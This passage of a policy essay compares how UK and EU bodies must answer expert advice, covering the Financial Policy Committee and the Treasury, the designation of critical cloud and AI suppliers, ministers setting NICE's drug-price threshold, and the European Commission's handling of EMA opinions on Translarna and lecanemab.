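| 9Q(3) | The Committee | The PRA and FCA | Act on it, or notify the Committee of the reasons for not doing so | The recommendation and any refusal, in the Committee's meeting records |
| 9P | The Committee | The Treasury | None | The recommendation, in the meeting record |
| 9E | The Treasury | The Committee | State what it has done or intends to do, or why it will not act | Both letters, which the Treasury must also lay before Parliament |

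The Treasury can therefore demand reasons from the experts, but the experts cannot demand reasons from the Treasury.

### A mortgage limit, from recommendation to rule

Section 9Q(3) imposes a full comply-or-explain duty, and the Act calls it one. The duty applies only if the Committee says so when it makes the recommendation. The regulator must then respond "as soon as reasonably practicable", and must give reasons if "to any extent" it has not acted, which covers a regulator that adopts only part of a recommendation. The Committee must also justify its recommendation, with an estimate of costs and benefits where it can make one.

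In June 2014 the Committee recommended that the PRA and FCA limit mortgages of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more to 15 per cent of the number of new residential mortgages each lender made. The PRA wrote rules and the FCA issued general guidance, and the limit took effect that October. The duty evidently left the regulators some choice in how to act on the recommendation.

This is weaker evidence for the duty than it looks. The heads of both regulators sit on the Committee and can oppose a recommendation before the Committee issues it. If one of them lost the argument, the public might never know, because the published record does not have to identify who said what. A regulator that complies may have been persuaded, or may already have negotiated the recommendation down to something it could accept.

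### What the Treasury does with a recommendation

The Committee can recommend under section 9P that the Treasury bring a new activity within financial regulation. This power matters because lenders and traders can move business to areas the rules do not cover. Bennett and colleagues confirm that recipients other than the PRA and FCA have no statutory duty to respond. Parliament has since amended neighbouring provisions, but the text in force in March 2024 still did not require the Treasury to respond.

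The Committee also uses section 9P to ask for new powers. In the autumn of 2014 it asked the Treasury for a power to direct the regulators to limit mortgage lending relative to the value of the home or the borrower's income. For buy-to-let mortgages, the income measure would include how well the rent covered the interest. The Treasury consulted, and the power over loans to owner-occupiers took effect in April 2015. The Treasury held back the buy-to-let power for a separate consultation, and the Committee did not get it until more than two years after its original request.

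The Committee eventually got what it asked for, and the public learned something of the Treasury's thinking from its consultations. But the Treasury chose to consult on buy-to-let separately, and could have dropped the matter without explanation. If the wording of section 9Q(3) had applied, the Treasury would have had to give the Committee a written reason for the part it had not done.

A few other rules partly fill this gap. The Bank must publish a record of each Committee meeting within six weeks, including any recommendations to the Treasury, unless the Committee thinks publication would be against the public interest. Anyone can then ask ministers what they intend to do. The Governor and the Chancellor must also meet after each of the Committee's twice-yearly reports, and the Treasury must publish a record of the meeting within six weeks, with a similar exception.

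In practice, that record can appear months after the meeting and contain little detail. The Chancellor and the Governor met on 26 February 2026 to discuss a report published the previous December, and the government's website dates the *Meeting minutes* (2026) to 16 July, twenty weeks after the meeting. The minutes state that the Chancellor "noted" the report's assessment of the risks. The Act does not require the two to discuss any particular recommendation, or the Chancellor to answer one.

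Parliament offers a better route, though it depends on MPs taking an interest. If a select committee adopts one of the Financial Policy Committee's proposals as its own, the Treasury will normally reply within two months.

A duty to reply would still leave the Treasury to decide whether to extend regulation to new activities, and an elected government should arguably have the last word on that.

### The letters between the Chancellor and the Committee

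The duty in section 9E applies regularly, because the Treasury must send the Committee recommendations at least once a year. The most recent letter is HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), which the Chancellor, John Healey, sent to the Governor, Andrew Bailey, on 28 October. Healey asked the Committee to deliver its planned reforms to the rules on bank capital (the money from shareholders and similar investors that absorbs a bank's losses) "as quickly as possible", and expected further proposals from the next stage of its review. He also wanted the Committee to improve access to home ownership without endangering stability, and to consider how the limit on high loan-to-income mortgages could help.

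In the previous year's exchange, for example, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, wrote on 26 November 2025, and Bailey (2025) replied for the Committee on 19 December. He welcomed the recommendations and responded under each of the Treasury's headings. On mortgages, he said the Committee had already recommended letting individual lenders make a larger share of their loans at high multiples of income. On bank capital, he said the Committee had lowered its system-wide benchmark from about 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. He added that materially lower requirements could significantly reduce expected long-run economic output.

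Bailey's reply supports the government's aim, makes some concessions and indicates roughly where the Committee would resist going further. Readers can compare the reply with the request and judge it for themselves, but section 9P does not guarantee that they can do so when the Committee makes a recommendation to the government. Ten months later the new Chancellor welcomed the mortgage change and asked for more.

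The letters are not good evidence of political capture. The Act requires the Committee to support the government's economic policy so far as its main objective allows, and lets the Treasury specify what that policy is. The pressure is lawful and public. Still, the Committee has more reason to give way than the Treasury does, because it must explain each refusal to the Treasury every year and gets no explanation when the Treasury ignores the Committee.

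Appointments are harder to judge. The Chancellor chooses the outside members, after considering whether a candidate has interests that could substantially affect the work. Financial News' *Chancellor appoints former JPMorgan vice chairman Daniel Pinto* (2026) reports that Pinto will replace Jonathan Hall from 4 January 2027 for a three-year term. A former senior banker knows a great deal about how banks respond to rules, and may also sympathise with banks' complaints about those rules. One appointment proves nothing either way, but a Chancellor who wants different advice can use appointments as well as the annual letter.

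### The European Systemic Risk Board's grades

The European Union requires governments as well as regulators to answer recommendations. Its European Systemic Risk Board, set up by Regulation 1092/2010, watches for the same kinds of risk across the EU. It cannot issue binding orders, but it can address recommendations to member states, national authorities and EU bodies. Under what the Board calls "act or explain", recipients must tell the Board and the Council, where national ministers meet, what they have done in response, or adequately justify doing nothing.

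The Board then grades the answers. It grades a recipient that has acted as fully compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. If a recipient has not acted, the Board grades its explanation as sufficient or insufficient. A finance ministry with a good reason for refusing can therefore receive a better grade than one that made a weak attempt to comply.

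British law has no equivalent of the second mark. A regulator that refuses a recommendation under section 9Q(3) must give its reasons, but the Act does not provide for anyone to judge whether they are good enough. The European Board grades responses to its own recommendations, so it is hardly neutral, and a bad grade carries no fine. Its main sanction is to inform the Council and the other EU institutions concerned. It can also keep a recommendation confidential, in which case the public will not see how anyone responded. But when the Board does publish its grades, a minister who fails to answer gets a bad mark, whereas a Chancellor who fails to answer under section 9P faces no consequence.

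### Designating critical technology suppliers

The British arrangement closest to designating AI systems as high-risk is the regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Banks and insurers now run much of their business on computers rented from a few cloud companies, and supervising each firm separately does not deal with this shared weakness. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) traces the regime to concern about the systemic risks of relying on so few suppliers.

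Chapter 3C of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, added in 2023, lets the Treasury decide which suppliers to designate as critical. It can designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how far essential services depend on the supplier, and the number and type of firms that use it. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so a company cannot work out from its customer list whether it qualifies.

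Before designating a supplier, the Treasury must consult the Bank, the PRA and the FCA. It must also notify the company and consider any written objections. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes how this should run:

1. A regulator will probably start the process with a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in it, it writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond.
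3. The Treasury decides within another three months and tells the supplier which of its services count as material.
4. The Treasury makes the designation through regulations.

The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* states that the Treasury generally relies on the regulators' recommendations but may designate a supplier without one. The regulators will also review from time to time whether each designated supplier still meets the criteria, and advise the Treasury accordingly.

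Chapter 3C does not require the Treasury to publish the regulators' advice, or to give reasons for following or rejecting it. But if a regulator such as the FCA orders a designated cloud company to fix something, it must give written reasons, and the company can refer the order to a tribunal. A company that objects to being designated cannot refer that decision to the tribunal and would have to seek judicial review.

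The gap matters most for suppliers that the Treasury leaves out. Suppose the regulators recommend six companies and the Treasury designates four. The banks' customers would suffer if one of the other two failed, but they have no way of learning that the regulators wanted it included. A court might order the Treasury to give reasons to a designated company out of fairness, but it is hard to see who would challenge a decision that nobody has announced.

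### Parliament presses for AI and cloud designations

The Treasury was slow to use its new power to designate suppliers. The provisions came into force in August 2023, but by the start of 2026 it had designated none. The regulators' detailed rules came into force in January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it.

In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, reported on AI in finance. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, the MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year and could not see why designation had taken so long. The MPs also proposed that the Financial Policy Committee monitor progress and, if necessary, use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

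According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (April 2026), the Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence to support decisions on possible designations. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, told Computer Weekly that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury".

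On 10 July the Treasury announced that its first four designations would cover the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, effective three days later. It had held the power to designate suppliers for nearly three years, and the rules had been ready for eighteen months. Pressure from MPs may have sped up the designations, but the Treasury had evidently begun collecting evidence by April and might have made them anyway.

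The announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, repeats the general criteria and names the four companies, but does not explain how each met those criteria. The FCA's statement, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), does not disclose what the regulators had recommended. Outsiders cannot tell from the two announcements whether the Treasury followed the regulators' advice, so the arrangement fails part of the accountability test even if every decision was sensible.

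The MPs welcomed the designations. They also said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as finance used more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury designated five more suppliers: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Wraight reports that the government expects the total to remain small.

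None of the nine suppliers is mainly a developer of AI models. Google and Microsoft build them, but the regulators oversee only those of their services on which the financial system depends. A model that a bank rents through a designated cloud may be covered, but if the bank buys the same model directly from a developer that the Treasury has not designated, the regulators can question the bank about it but have no powers over the developer under this regime.

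The Financial Policy Committee is becoming more worried about this kind of dependence. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to stability and linking financial firms through common technologies and providers. Section 9P is broad enough for the Committee to recommend that the Treasury designate an AI developer, as the MPs suggested in January. Such a recommendation would normally become public within six weeks, and the Treasury would not have to answer it.

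## Medicines in the English health service: ministers set the price threshold and NICE applies it

In the English health service, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body founded in 1999, judges whether each new medicine is worth its price to the National Health Service (NHS). Ministers stay out of these individual decisions, unlike Kenneth Clarke, who decided every change in interest rates himself, and the Treasury, which decides on each supplier it designates. Since March 2026 ministers have had the power to set the price threshold that NICE applies. This is not a comply-or-explain duty, because ministers receive no advice on particular drugs that they could follow or reject.

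### How NICE appraises a medicine

In a technology appraisal, an independent committee compares a new medicine with the treatment patients already get. Whether a company may sell the medicine is a separate licensing decision. The company submits evidence and a price, and the committee also hears from patients, carers and clinical experts.

To compare drugs for different illnesses, NICE measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, or an equivalent combination of longer life and better health (NICE, 2025). If a drug raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7 for five years, on a scale where 1 is perfect health, the gain is 0.1 times 5, or half a QALY. If the drug costs £16,000 more than current treatment, the NHS would be paying £32,000 per QALY.

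For about twenty years NICE's limit was normally between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessment, *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE adopted this range in 2004 to reflect its committees' past decisions, as a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. NICE recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year.

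The NHS in England must by law fund what NICE recommends in these appraisals, normally within three months of the final guidance. It cannot refuse, even if it gives reasons. The threshold therefore commits public money to every later drug that meets it. The NHS has more freedom with NICE's other guidance, which it only has to take fully into account.

The law forbids ministers from directing NICE on the substance of its guidance. Until 2026, only NICE's board could change the price threshold, and only for reasons connected with health and social care.

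### The American trade deal and the new power

On 1 December 2025 the government announced a medicines deal with the United States. According to *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, an analysis by health economists at OHE, Britain would raise its spending on medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of GDP, and its drug exports to the United States would face no tariffs for at least three years. The government also agreed to raise NICE's threshold range to £25,000–£35,000, although it had no legal power to do so. Eight days later it opened a five-week consultation on giving itself that power.

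The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses from members of the public, professionals and organisations, including drug companies.

| Proposition | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' power should cover only the standard threshold | 24% | 57% |
| The power should apply to all NICE guidance that makes recommendations on health spending | 34% | 53% |
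| NICE should not have to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction | 14% | 76% |

The 57 per cent is easy to misread because it includes many respondents who did not want ministers to have any such power, and others, particularly businesses, who wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. No question covered whether ministers should have the power at all. In its response, *NICE Changes to NICE regulations (Cost effectiveness threshold)*, the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that the wording produced a binary answer that gave the Health Secretary control. The 76 per cent is clearer, since majorities of individuals, professionals and organisations each wanted NICE to keep its duty to consult. Respondents chose to take part, so none of these figures measures public opinion. The government decided that the concerns raised should not materially change its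 proposals.

The regulations took effect on 24 March 2026, and NICE began using the higher range in April, about four months after the announcement. By comparison, the initial assessment of a single promising medicine takes twelve months, though NICE and NHS England are trying to cut this to six, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines*.

### A drug that costs £32,000 per QALY

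Suppose the committee for the £32,000 drug met in February 2026 and decided to accept at most £30,000 per QALY, so the drug failed. Under NICE's transitional rules, the company could point out that the new threshold might change the result, and NICE would hold back its guidance until the minister's direction arrived. It would then add £5,000 to the committee's maximum without another committee discussion. With the maximum at £35,000, the drug would pass and the NHS would have to pay for it, even though the trial results, side effects and price had not changed since February.

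Committees do not have to go to the top of the range, so their judgement still matters. A drug at £32,000 benefits from the extra £5,000 only if the committee's old maximum was at least £27,000. If the old maximum was £25,000, the new one would be £30,000 and the drug would still fail.

The company can also change its price. A drug that gains half a QALY could cost at most £15,000 more than current treatment under a £30,000 maximum, and £17,500 more under a £35,000 one. In February, a company asking £16,000 more might have cut its price by £1,000 a patient to win approval. A company launching the same drug in May would not need to, and could raise the price by £1,500 instead. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expected higher prices to be the main effect, because companies typically price up to the threshold. NICE evidently expected companies to respond too. It normally applies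 new methods only to evaluations that have not yet begun, but its *Rationale for implementation approach* says that doing so this time could have led companies to delay or abandon appraisals while they waited for the higher limit.

NICE estimated that the higher range would let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year. In a July letter quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), James Murray, the Health Secretary, put the number of additional medicines since April at nine. Some of these were probably appraisals that NICE had paused over the winter, so the count is a poor guide to the yearly rate. The drug industry's trade body has since estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026). These figures exclude patients who would lose out if the NHS cut something else to pay for the drugs.

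### Is the threshold a political choice?

The government argued that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. NICE's remit does not cover trade, investment or economic growth, so its board could not have weighed a tariff against the cost of a drug. Ministers can weigh the two, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. NICE would still judge each medicine and choose its own methods.

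NICE accepted that ministers would set the threshold. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said it was right for government to decide the level of health spending in a service funded by general taxation. NICE's agreement is not strong evidence for the arrangement, since the Department sponsors NICE, but the economists at OHE also thought that elected ministers should arguably set the threshold.

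But how much to spend on health is a separate question from how much of that should go to new drugs. A higher threshold does not by itself give the NHS more money, and the Royal College expected the extra cost to come out of existing health budgets. Suppose the NHS can gain a QALY for every £15,000 it spends on other care. For each QALY gained from a drug that costs £32,000 per QALY, other patients would then lose slightly more than two. Ministers must decide whether tariff-free exports justify that loss, but the £15,000 is a factual estimate that economists can check. If a minister chooses a threshold without publishing such an estimate, the public cannot judge the trade-off.

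Estimates of the deal's harm are high but uncertain. In July the Morning Star's *Campaigners call on Burnham to 'red card' pharma deal with US* (2026) reported research in the British Medical Journal estimating that the deal would divert £45 billion from patient care and cause 229,000 excess deaths in England. These figures cover the whole deal, including the promised rise in spending, so they do not show the effect of the threshold alone. They would also be much lower if the Treasury provided new money for the drugs.

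Other critics object to how the change came about. Just Treatment's *Resist Trump's NHS attack* (2026), a fundraiser for a court case against the government, describes "relentless pressure" from Donald Trump and the pharmaceutical industry. The campaigner Dearden (2026), in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*, accuses the government of putting Trump and the industry ahead of patients.

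The government's impact assessment openly lists a better commercial environment for life sciences among the reasons for the increase. Companies did not get everything they wanted. The government limited ministers' power to setting the threshold, although 62 per cent of business respondents opposed that limit. The industry's pressure is therefore clearly documented, but the calculation behind the £5,000 increase is not. OHE asked whether any evidence supported the new range. The obvious alternative explanation is that the negotiators simply agreed on £5,000.

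### What ministers have to publish

The Department's account of the regulations mentions no duty on ministers to consult, publish their evidence or give reasons when changing the threshold. It says their decisions must be fair and reasonable under the general law, and that the government "intends to engage as appropriate" with interested parties. Merron (2026), in *Prescription Drugs*, told the House of Lords there should be "a high bar" for changing the threshold. The plan to engage and the "high bar" are statements of intent, and a later minister could take a different view of what is appropriate.

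The regulations also removed a duty, since NICE no longer has to consult on changes to its methods that follow from a direction. The government argued that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number that belonged to elected ministers. That explains why NICE should not run the consultation, but not why ministers shouldn't. (NICE may still consult on how to apply a new threshold, and it did so in January.)

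NICE did advise on one point, proposing that the increase apply across all its guidance. The government instead limited its power to set the threshold to medicines and other technologies under appraisal, including treatments for very rare diseases. The closest the government came to explaining this in its response was to say that the threshold concerns spending on innovative new treatments. A comply-or-explain duty would have required it to answer NICE's proposal directly.

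OHE wanted ministers to have a transparent way of receiving and reviewing evidence before they change the threshold again. The Department's impact assessment had not quantified costs or benefits, reasoning that these would arise only when ministers used the power, which they did within weeks. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, to look at the deal's value for money, citing the lack of a comprehensive impact assessment (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

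Parliament had little influence over the change. The regulations became law without a vote, although either House could have annulled them. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records the attempts to scrutinise them. A Lords committee found that the explanatory material gave too little information about the policy's aims and how it would work. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, drawn from both Houses, reported that ministers had made the regulations through an unusual or unexpected use of their power. Its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* records this criticism only four times among the 1,324 instruments examined in the session. Members of both Houses tabled motions to annul the regulations, but these lapsed when the session ended on 29 April.

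Ministers published the joint text of the American deal only on 13 April, as Narayan (2026) told the Commons, so nobody answering the consultation could have read it. In *Medical Treatments*, Ahmed (2026) was asked how Parliament and the public would scrutinise changes to the threshold. He replied that NICE was already using the new threshold, and cited talks with NICE and the industry, a written statement and letters to two committee chairs.

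Just Treatment and another campaign group, Global Justice Now, have asked the courts to rule that the government changed the law unlawfully. By early June they were waiting for permission to proceed.

### Setting a line for AI

In the hiring-software example, a minister following the NICE model might set a limit of 10 wrongful rejections per thousand qualified applicants. The regulator would test each product and classify any that exceeded the limit as high-risk. The minister could tighten the limit for every product at once but could not exempt a favoured company. Parliament could debate the limit itself instead of hundreds of separate decisions.

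A drug company has good reason to supply evidence to NICE, because the NHS will buy its product if NICE recommends it. A software company, by contrast, would rather avoid having its system designated high-risk, so the regulator would need powers to demand evidence and run its own tests.

The model also depends on agreement about what to measure, and people can dispute even how QALYs are counted. Some respondents wanted ministers to control the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits. Suppose a treatment costs £20,000 now and produces one QALY twenty years later. Discounted at 3.5 per cent a year, that QALY counts as about half, so the treatment costs nearly £40,000 per QALY and exceeds even the new threshold. At 1.5 per cent, it costs about £27,000 per QALY and could have met the old one. A seemingly technical change to the discount rate can therefore matter more than the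 £5,000 that ministers added to the threshold.

The quality-of-life scores are also open to argument, because someone has to judge how bad one state of health is compared with another. NICE leaves much of this to the public. Its new scores draw on the judgements of 1,200 people and replace data from the 1990s, according to slides from NICE (2025). They may change which drugs are cost-effective without any direction from a minister.

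AI regulation has no measure as well established as the QALY. The EU uses the amount of computation used to train a model as one threshold, but that measures scale and only indirectly harm. Error rates are closer to what people care about, but they depend on which people the regulator counts. Suppose a minister sets a limit of 10 wrongful rejections per thousand qualified applicants for hiring software. Through one product, 100,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 10,000 of them over 55, and the software wrongly rejects 540 of the younger applicants and 260 of the older ones. The rate is 8 per thousand overall, which is within the limit, but 26 per thousand among the older group. Whoever chooses between the two rates decides whether the product is high-risk, and a duty that made the minister explain only the limit would not cover that choice.

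## Medicines approval in the EU: the Commission must explain when it differs from the European Medicines Agency

A company needs approval to sell a new medicine before a health service can consider whether it is worth its price. For many new medicines in the European Union, including those for cancer, diabetes and rare diseases, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) examines the evidence and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The Commission receives an EMA opinion on each product and must explain in detail if it wants to decide differently, whereas British ministers can change NICE's price threshold without responding to anyone's advice. The duty to explain does not cover asking EMA to look again before a decision, which the Commission did in two recent cases.

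### From opinion to decision

The procedure comes from Article 10 and neighbouring articles of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004). The EU has amended the regulation since, but in the original text the steps run as follows:

1. The company applies to EMA. An expert committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, has 210 days to give an opinion, not counting time spent waiting for the company to supply more information. If the opinion is unfavourable, the company can ask for a re-examination.
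2. EMA sends the final opinion, with reasons, to the Commission, the member states and the company within 15 days.
3. The Commission drafts a decision within another 15 days. If the draft does not follow the opinion, the Commission must annex "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences".
4. Member states have 22 days to comment in writing. They can also ask for a meeting of the Standing Committee, on which their governments sit, if they give detailed reasons.
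5. The Commission takes the final decision within 15 days of the end of the committee's procedure.

The four periods after the opinion add up to 67 days, the normal wait that EMA mentions in its published opinions. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)664* (2008) shows that the Commission kept the duty to explain when it proposed rewording Article 10 in 2008.

Under Article 10, the Commission sends its explanation to governments and the company. A separate article requires the reasons for every refusal to be made public, but neither Article 10 nor the article on approvals requires the Commission to publish its explanation when it approves a medicine against EMA's advice.

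The regulation's preamble also limits the Commission's decisions to a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy and excludes economic considerations, so the Commission could not trade an approval for lower tariffs. It must still make a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. In *Artegodan*, a 2002 judgment on slimming drugs, the EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) held that the deciding authority may consider only public health, but has discretion in weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks.

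The Commission rarely uses that discretion to disagree with EMA. The frequency is hard to quantify, but the trade press describes even a request to reconsider as unusual. Pink Sheet's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna* called one such request "a very rare move", and BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer’s therapy again under scrutiny at EMA’s CHMP* (2025) called another "uncommon".

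### Translarna, 2023 to 2025

Translarna is a drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease that gradually weakens the muscles. In 2014 it received a conditional authorisation, which let the company, PTC Therapeutics, sell it while running further trials to confirm that it worked. The authorisation had to be renewed every year.

The trials did not confirm that Translarna worked. The first failed, but it suggested that patients whose walking was already getting worse might benefit, so EMA's committee asked for a second trial focusing on those patients. EMA (2024) reported that the distance they could walk in six minutes fell by about 82 metres over 18 months on Translarna and by 90 metres on a placebo, a difference small enough that it could easily have been chance. In a separate comparison of two patient registers, patients taking the drug kept walking about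 three and a half years longer than untreated patients. But the untreated patients' data came from 2006 to 2016 and the treated patients' from 2015 to 2022, and care such as physiotherapy had improved in between, so the committee could not tell how much of the difference, if any, was due to Translarna.

EMA advised against renewing Translarna's authorisation in September 2023, and again on 25 January 2024 after the company, PTC Therapeutics, asked for a re-examination. On the usual 67-day timetable, the Commission would have decided by about 1 April. In May it sent the opinion back, asking whether the data were comprehensive enough to judge the drug and whether extra evidence from outside the trials changed the answer. Conditional authorisations are meant for medicines whose evidence is still incomplete, so a "no" to the first question might have allowed another renewal. The company described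 the Commission's move as a decision not to adopt EMA's opinion, in a statement relayed to patients in *PTC Therapeutics Announces European Commission Returns Translarna™ Opinion to CHMP For Re-evaluation* (Cox, 2024).

Pink Sheet traced the request to scientific questions from member states' experts and to a March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a separate case, on the impartiality of the expert groups that advise EMA's committee. EMA responded to the ruling by convening a new group for Translarna and restarting the review from that stage, so the Commission's questions did not cause all of the delay.

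The extra evidence was thin. According to EMA (2024), it included three recent publications: a pooled analysis of trials that the committee had already assessed, a study of how far 12 clinicians agreed about using the drug, and a description of a new patient register. Parents, doctors and patient groups also submitted information. In June the committee answered that the data were comprehensive and that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. The company asked for another re-examination, and that October EMA confirmed the advice again in its announcement *Translarna*.

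The Commission finally followed it on 28 March 2025, as EMA records. But PTC Therapeutics (2025) said the same day that the Commission had pointed to legal provisions that individual countries could use to keep supplying the drug.

Translarna therefore kept its authorisation for almost a year longer than under the usual timetable. Because the authorisation ran from year to year, the delay had much the same effect as a renewal. But the Commission would have had to explain a renewal, because it would have contradicted EMA's advice.

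### Lecanemab, 2024 to 2025

The Commission questioned EMA's favourable opinion on lecanemab (sold as Leqembi), a drug that slightly slows early Alzheimer's disease but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. EMA's committee advised refusal in July 2024. The manufacturer, Eisai, then proposed excluding people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, who face the highest risk, and on 14 November the committee recommended approval for the remaining patients.

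EMA (2024) reports that, in this narrower group, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.22 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale of impairment, compared with 1.75 points for those on a placebo. Scans found swelling in 8.9 per cent of patients on the drug and 1.3 per cent on the placebo, and small bleeds in 12.9 per cent and 6.8 per cent respectively. Across the whole trial, most cases were not serious and caused no symptoms, but some were serious.

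A decision was due around 20 January 2025. By the end of that month, the Commission had asked the committee whether safety information that had emerged since November changed its opinion, and whether the safety conditions were worded clearly enough to be applied correctly. The committee had adopted its November opinion by majority vote, according to Alzheimer Europe (2025). On 24 February it agreed by consensus that the opinion could stand.

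The member states then failed to agree. Approval in the Standing Committee needs 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the vote on 21 March fell short. An Appeal Committee of the same governments met on 7 April and also reached "no opinion". This left the Commission free to approve or refuse the drug, according to Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab for the treatment of Alzheimer’s* (2025).

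The Commission approved the medicine on 15 April under strict conditions, five months after the opinion. In a statement quoted in Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission approves first disease-modifying treatment for Alzheimer’s disease in the EU* (2025), the Commission relied on EMA's finding that the benefits outweighed the risks for this group. Governments had twice prevented a majority by withholding their support, but none of them had to explain its vote because Article 10 places the duty to explain only on the Commission.

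### Why a request to reconsider needs no explanation

The duty to explain applies when the Commission drafts a decision that differs from EMA's opinion. While the Commission waits for EMA to reconsider, it has no such draft and does not have to explain itself. If EMA changes its advice, the Commission can follow the new version. If EMA refuses to change it, the Commission has gained several months and can still follow the original advice, as it did with both drugs. A count of departures from EMA's opinions would include neither case.

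On Translarna, the Commission asked whether the data were comprehensive, which did not commit it to anything. Both alternatives would have been harder. Adopting the opinion in the spring of 2024 would have removed the only authorised treatment for these patients. To renew the authorisation, the Commission would have had to argue in writing, and perhaps defend in court, that a comparison of two mismatched registers outweighed two failed trials. The Commission may not have asked in order to avoid these alternatives, but a decision-maker with weak reasons could use the same route.

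There are good reasons to allow such requests. New safety information about lecanemab emerged after the November opinion, and EMA's committee was probably better able to judge it than the Commission's officials. Article 10 provides for sending an application back to EMA if a member state's comments raise important new scientific questions that the opinion did not address. But the Commission decides whether the questions are important and new. The article does not require it to publish its reasons, and sets no limit on how many times it can ask.

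EMA published the substance of the Commission's questions and its committee's answers, so outsiders could at least see what the Commission was asking. The committee did not change its recommendation on either drug, which is some evidence that the questions did not influence its advice.

A less open process would be easier to abuse. In the hiring-software example, the minister could return the regulator's figure of 10,000 every spring with a new question about error rates. The 340 products in dispute would then stay free of the extra duties without the minister ever rejecting the advice.

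### What the Pfizer judgment requires

If the Commission rejects scientific advice, it must meet a demanding standard that the General Court set in a 2002 case about animal feed. For about 30 years, farmers had given pigs and poultry an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Denmark banned it, fearing that resistance could pass from animals to people and make related antibiotics useless in human medicine. In July 1998 the EU's Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition advised that the evidence did not justify Denmark's ban. The Commission proposed an EU-wide ban anyway, and the Council adopted it in December. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court and lost.

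According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), scientific advice does not bind a public authority unless legislation makes it binding. The politically responsible body decides whether to ban a product, but it must examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, including the experts' reasoning.

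*Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) quotes the strictest part of the judgment, which requires an institution that disregards an expert opinion to compare its own findings with the experts' and explain why it prefers its own. Its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with those in the opinion.

Politicians do not have to run their own experiments to meet this standard. The Council had relied partly on the scientific committee's analysis and partly on other research. But the court expected a public authority to obtain enough technical knowledge from its staff and advisers to understand the full significance of the experts' findings. In practice, it needs people who can identify where the experts' evidence is inconclusive and show from other work that a different conclusion is reasonable. The Commission will need such people for AI too, since it has powers over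 the most capable models.

The court also upheld a ban on a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although nobody had asked the scientific committee about it. Research on similar antibiotics gave the institutions a good enough basis for the ban. An institution with strong evidence of its own can therefore sometimes avoid asking for an opinion it might have to respond to. The Commission cannot do this with a new medicine, because every application goes through EMA.

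How hard the standard is to meet depends on whether the Commission disputes EMA's facts or its weighing of benefits and risks. To refuse lecanemab, the Commission could have accepted all of EMA's figures and argued that slowing decline by about half a point on an 18-point scale did not justify an extra 76 cases of brain swelling per thousand patients. *Pfizer* seems to allow this, since the court let the public authority decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society. To renew Translarna, however, the Commission would have needed statisticians to show that the registers were better evidence than the trials. In *Evans*, Lord Mance drew a similar distinction between weighing interests and finding facts.

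### Whether the experts become the real deciders

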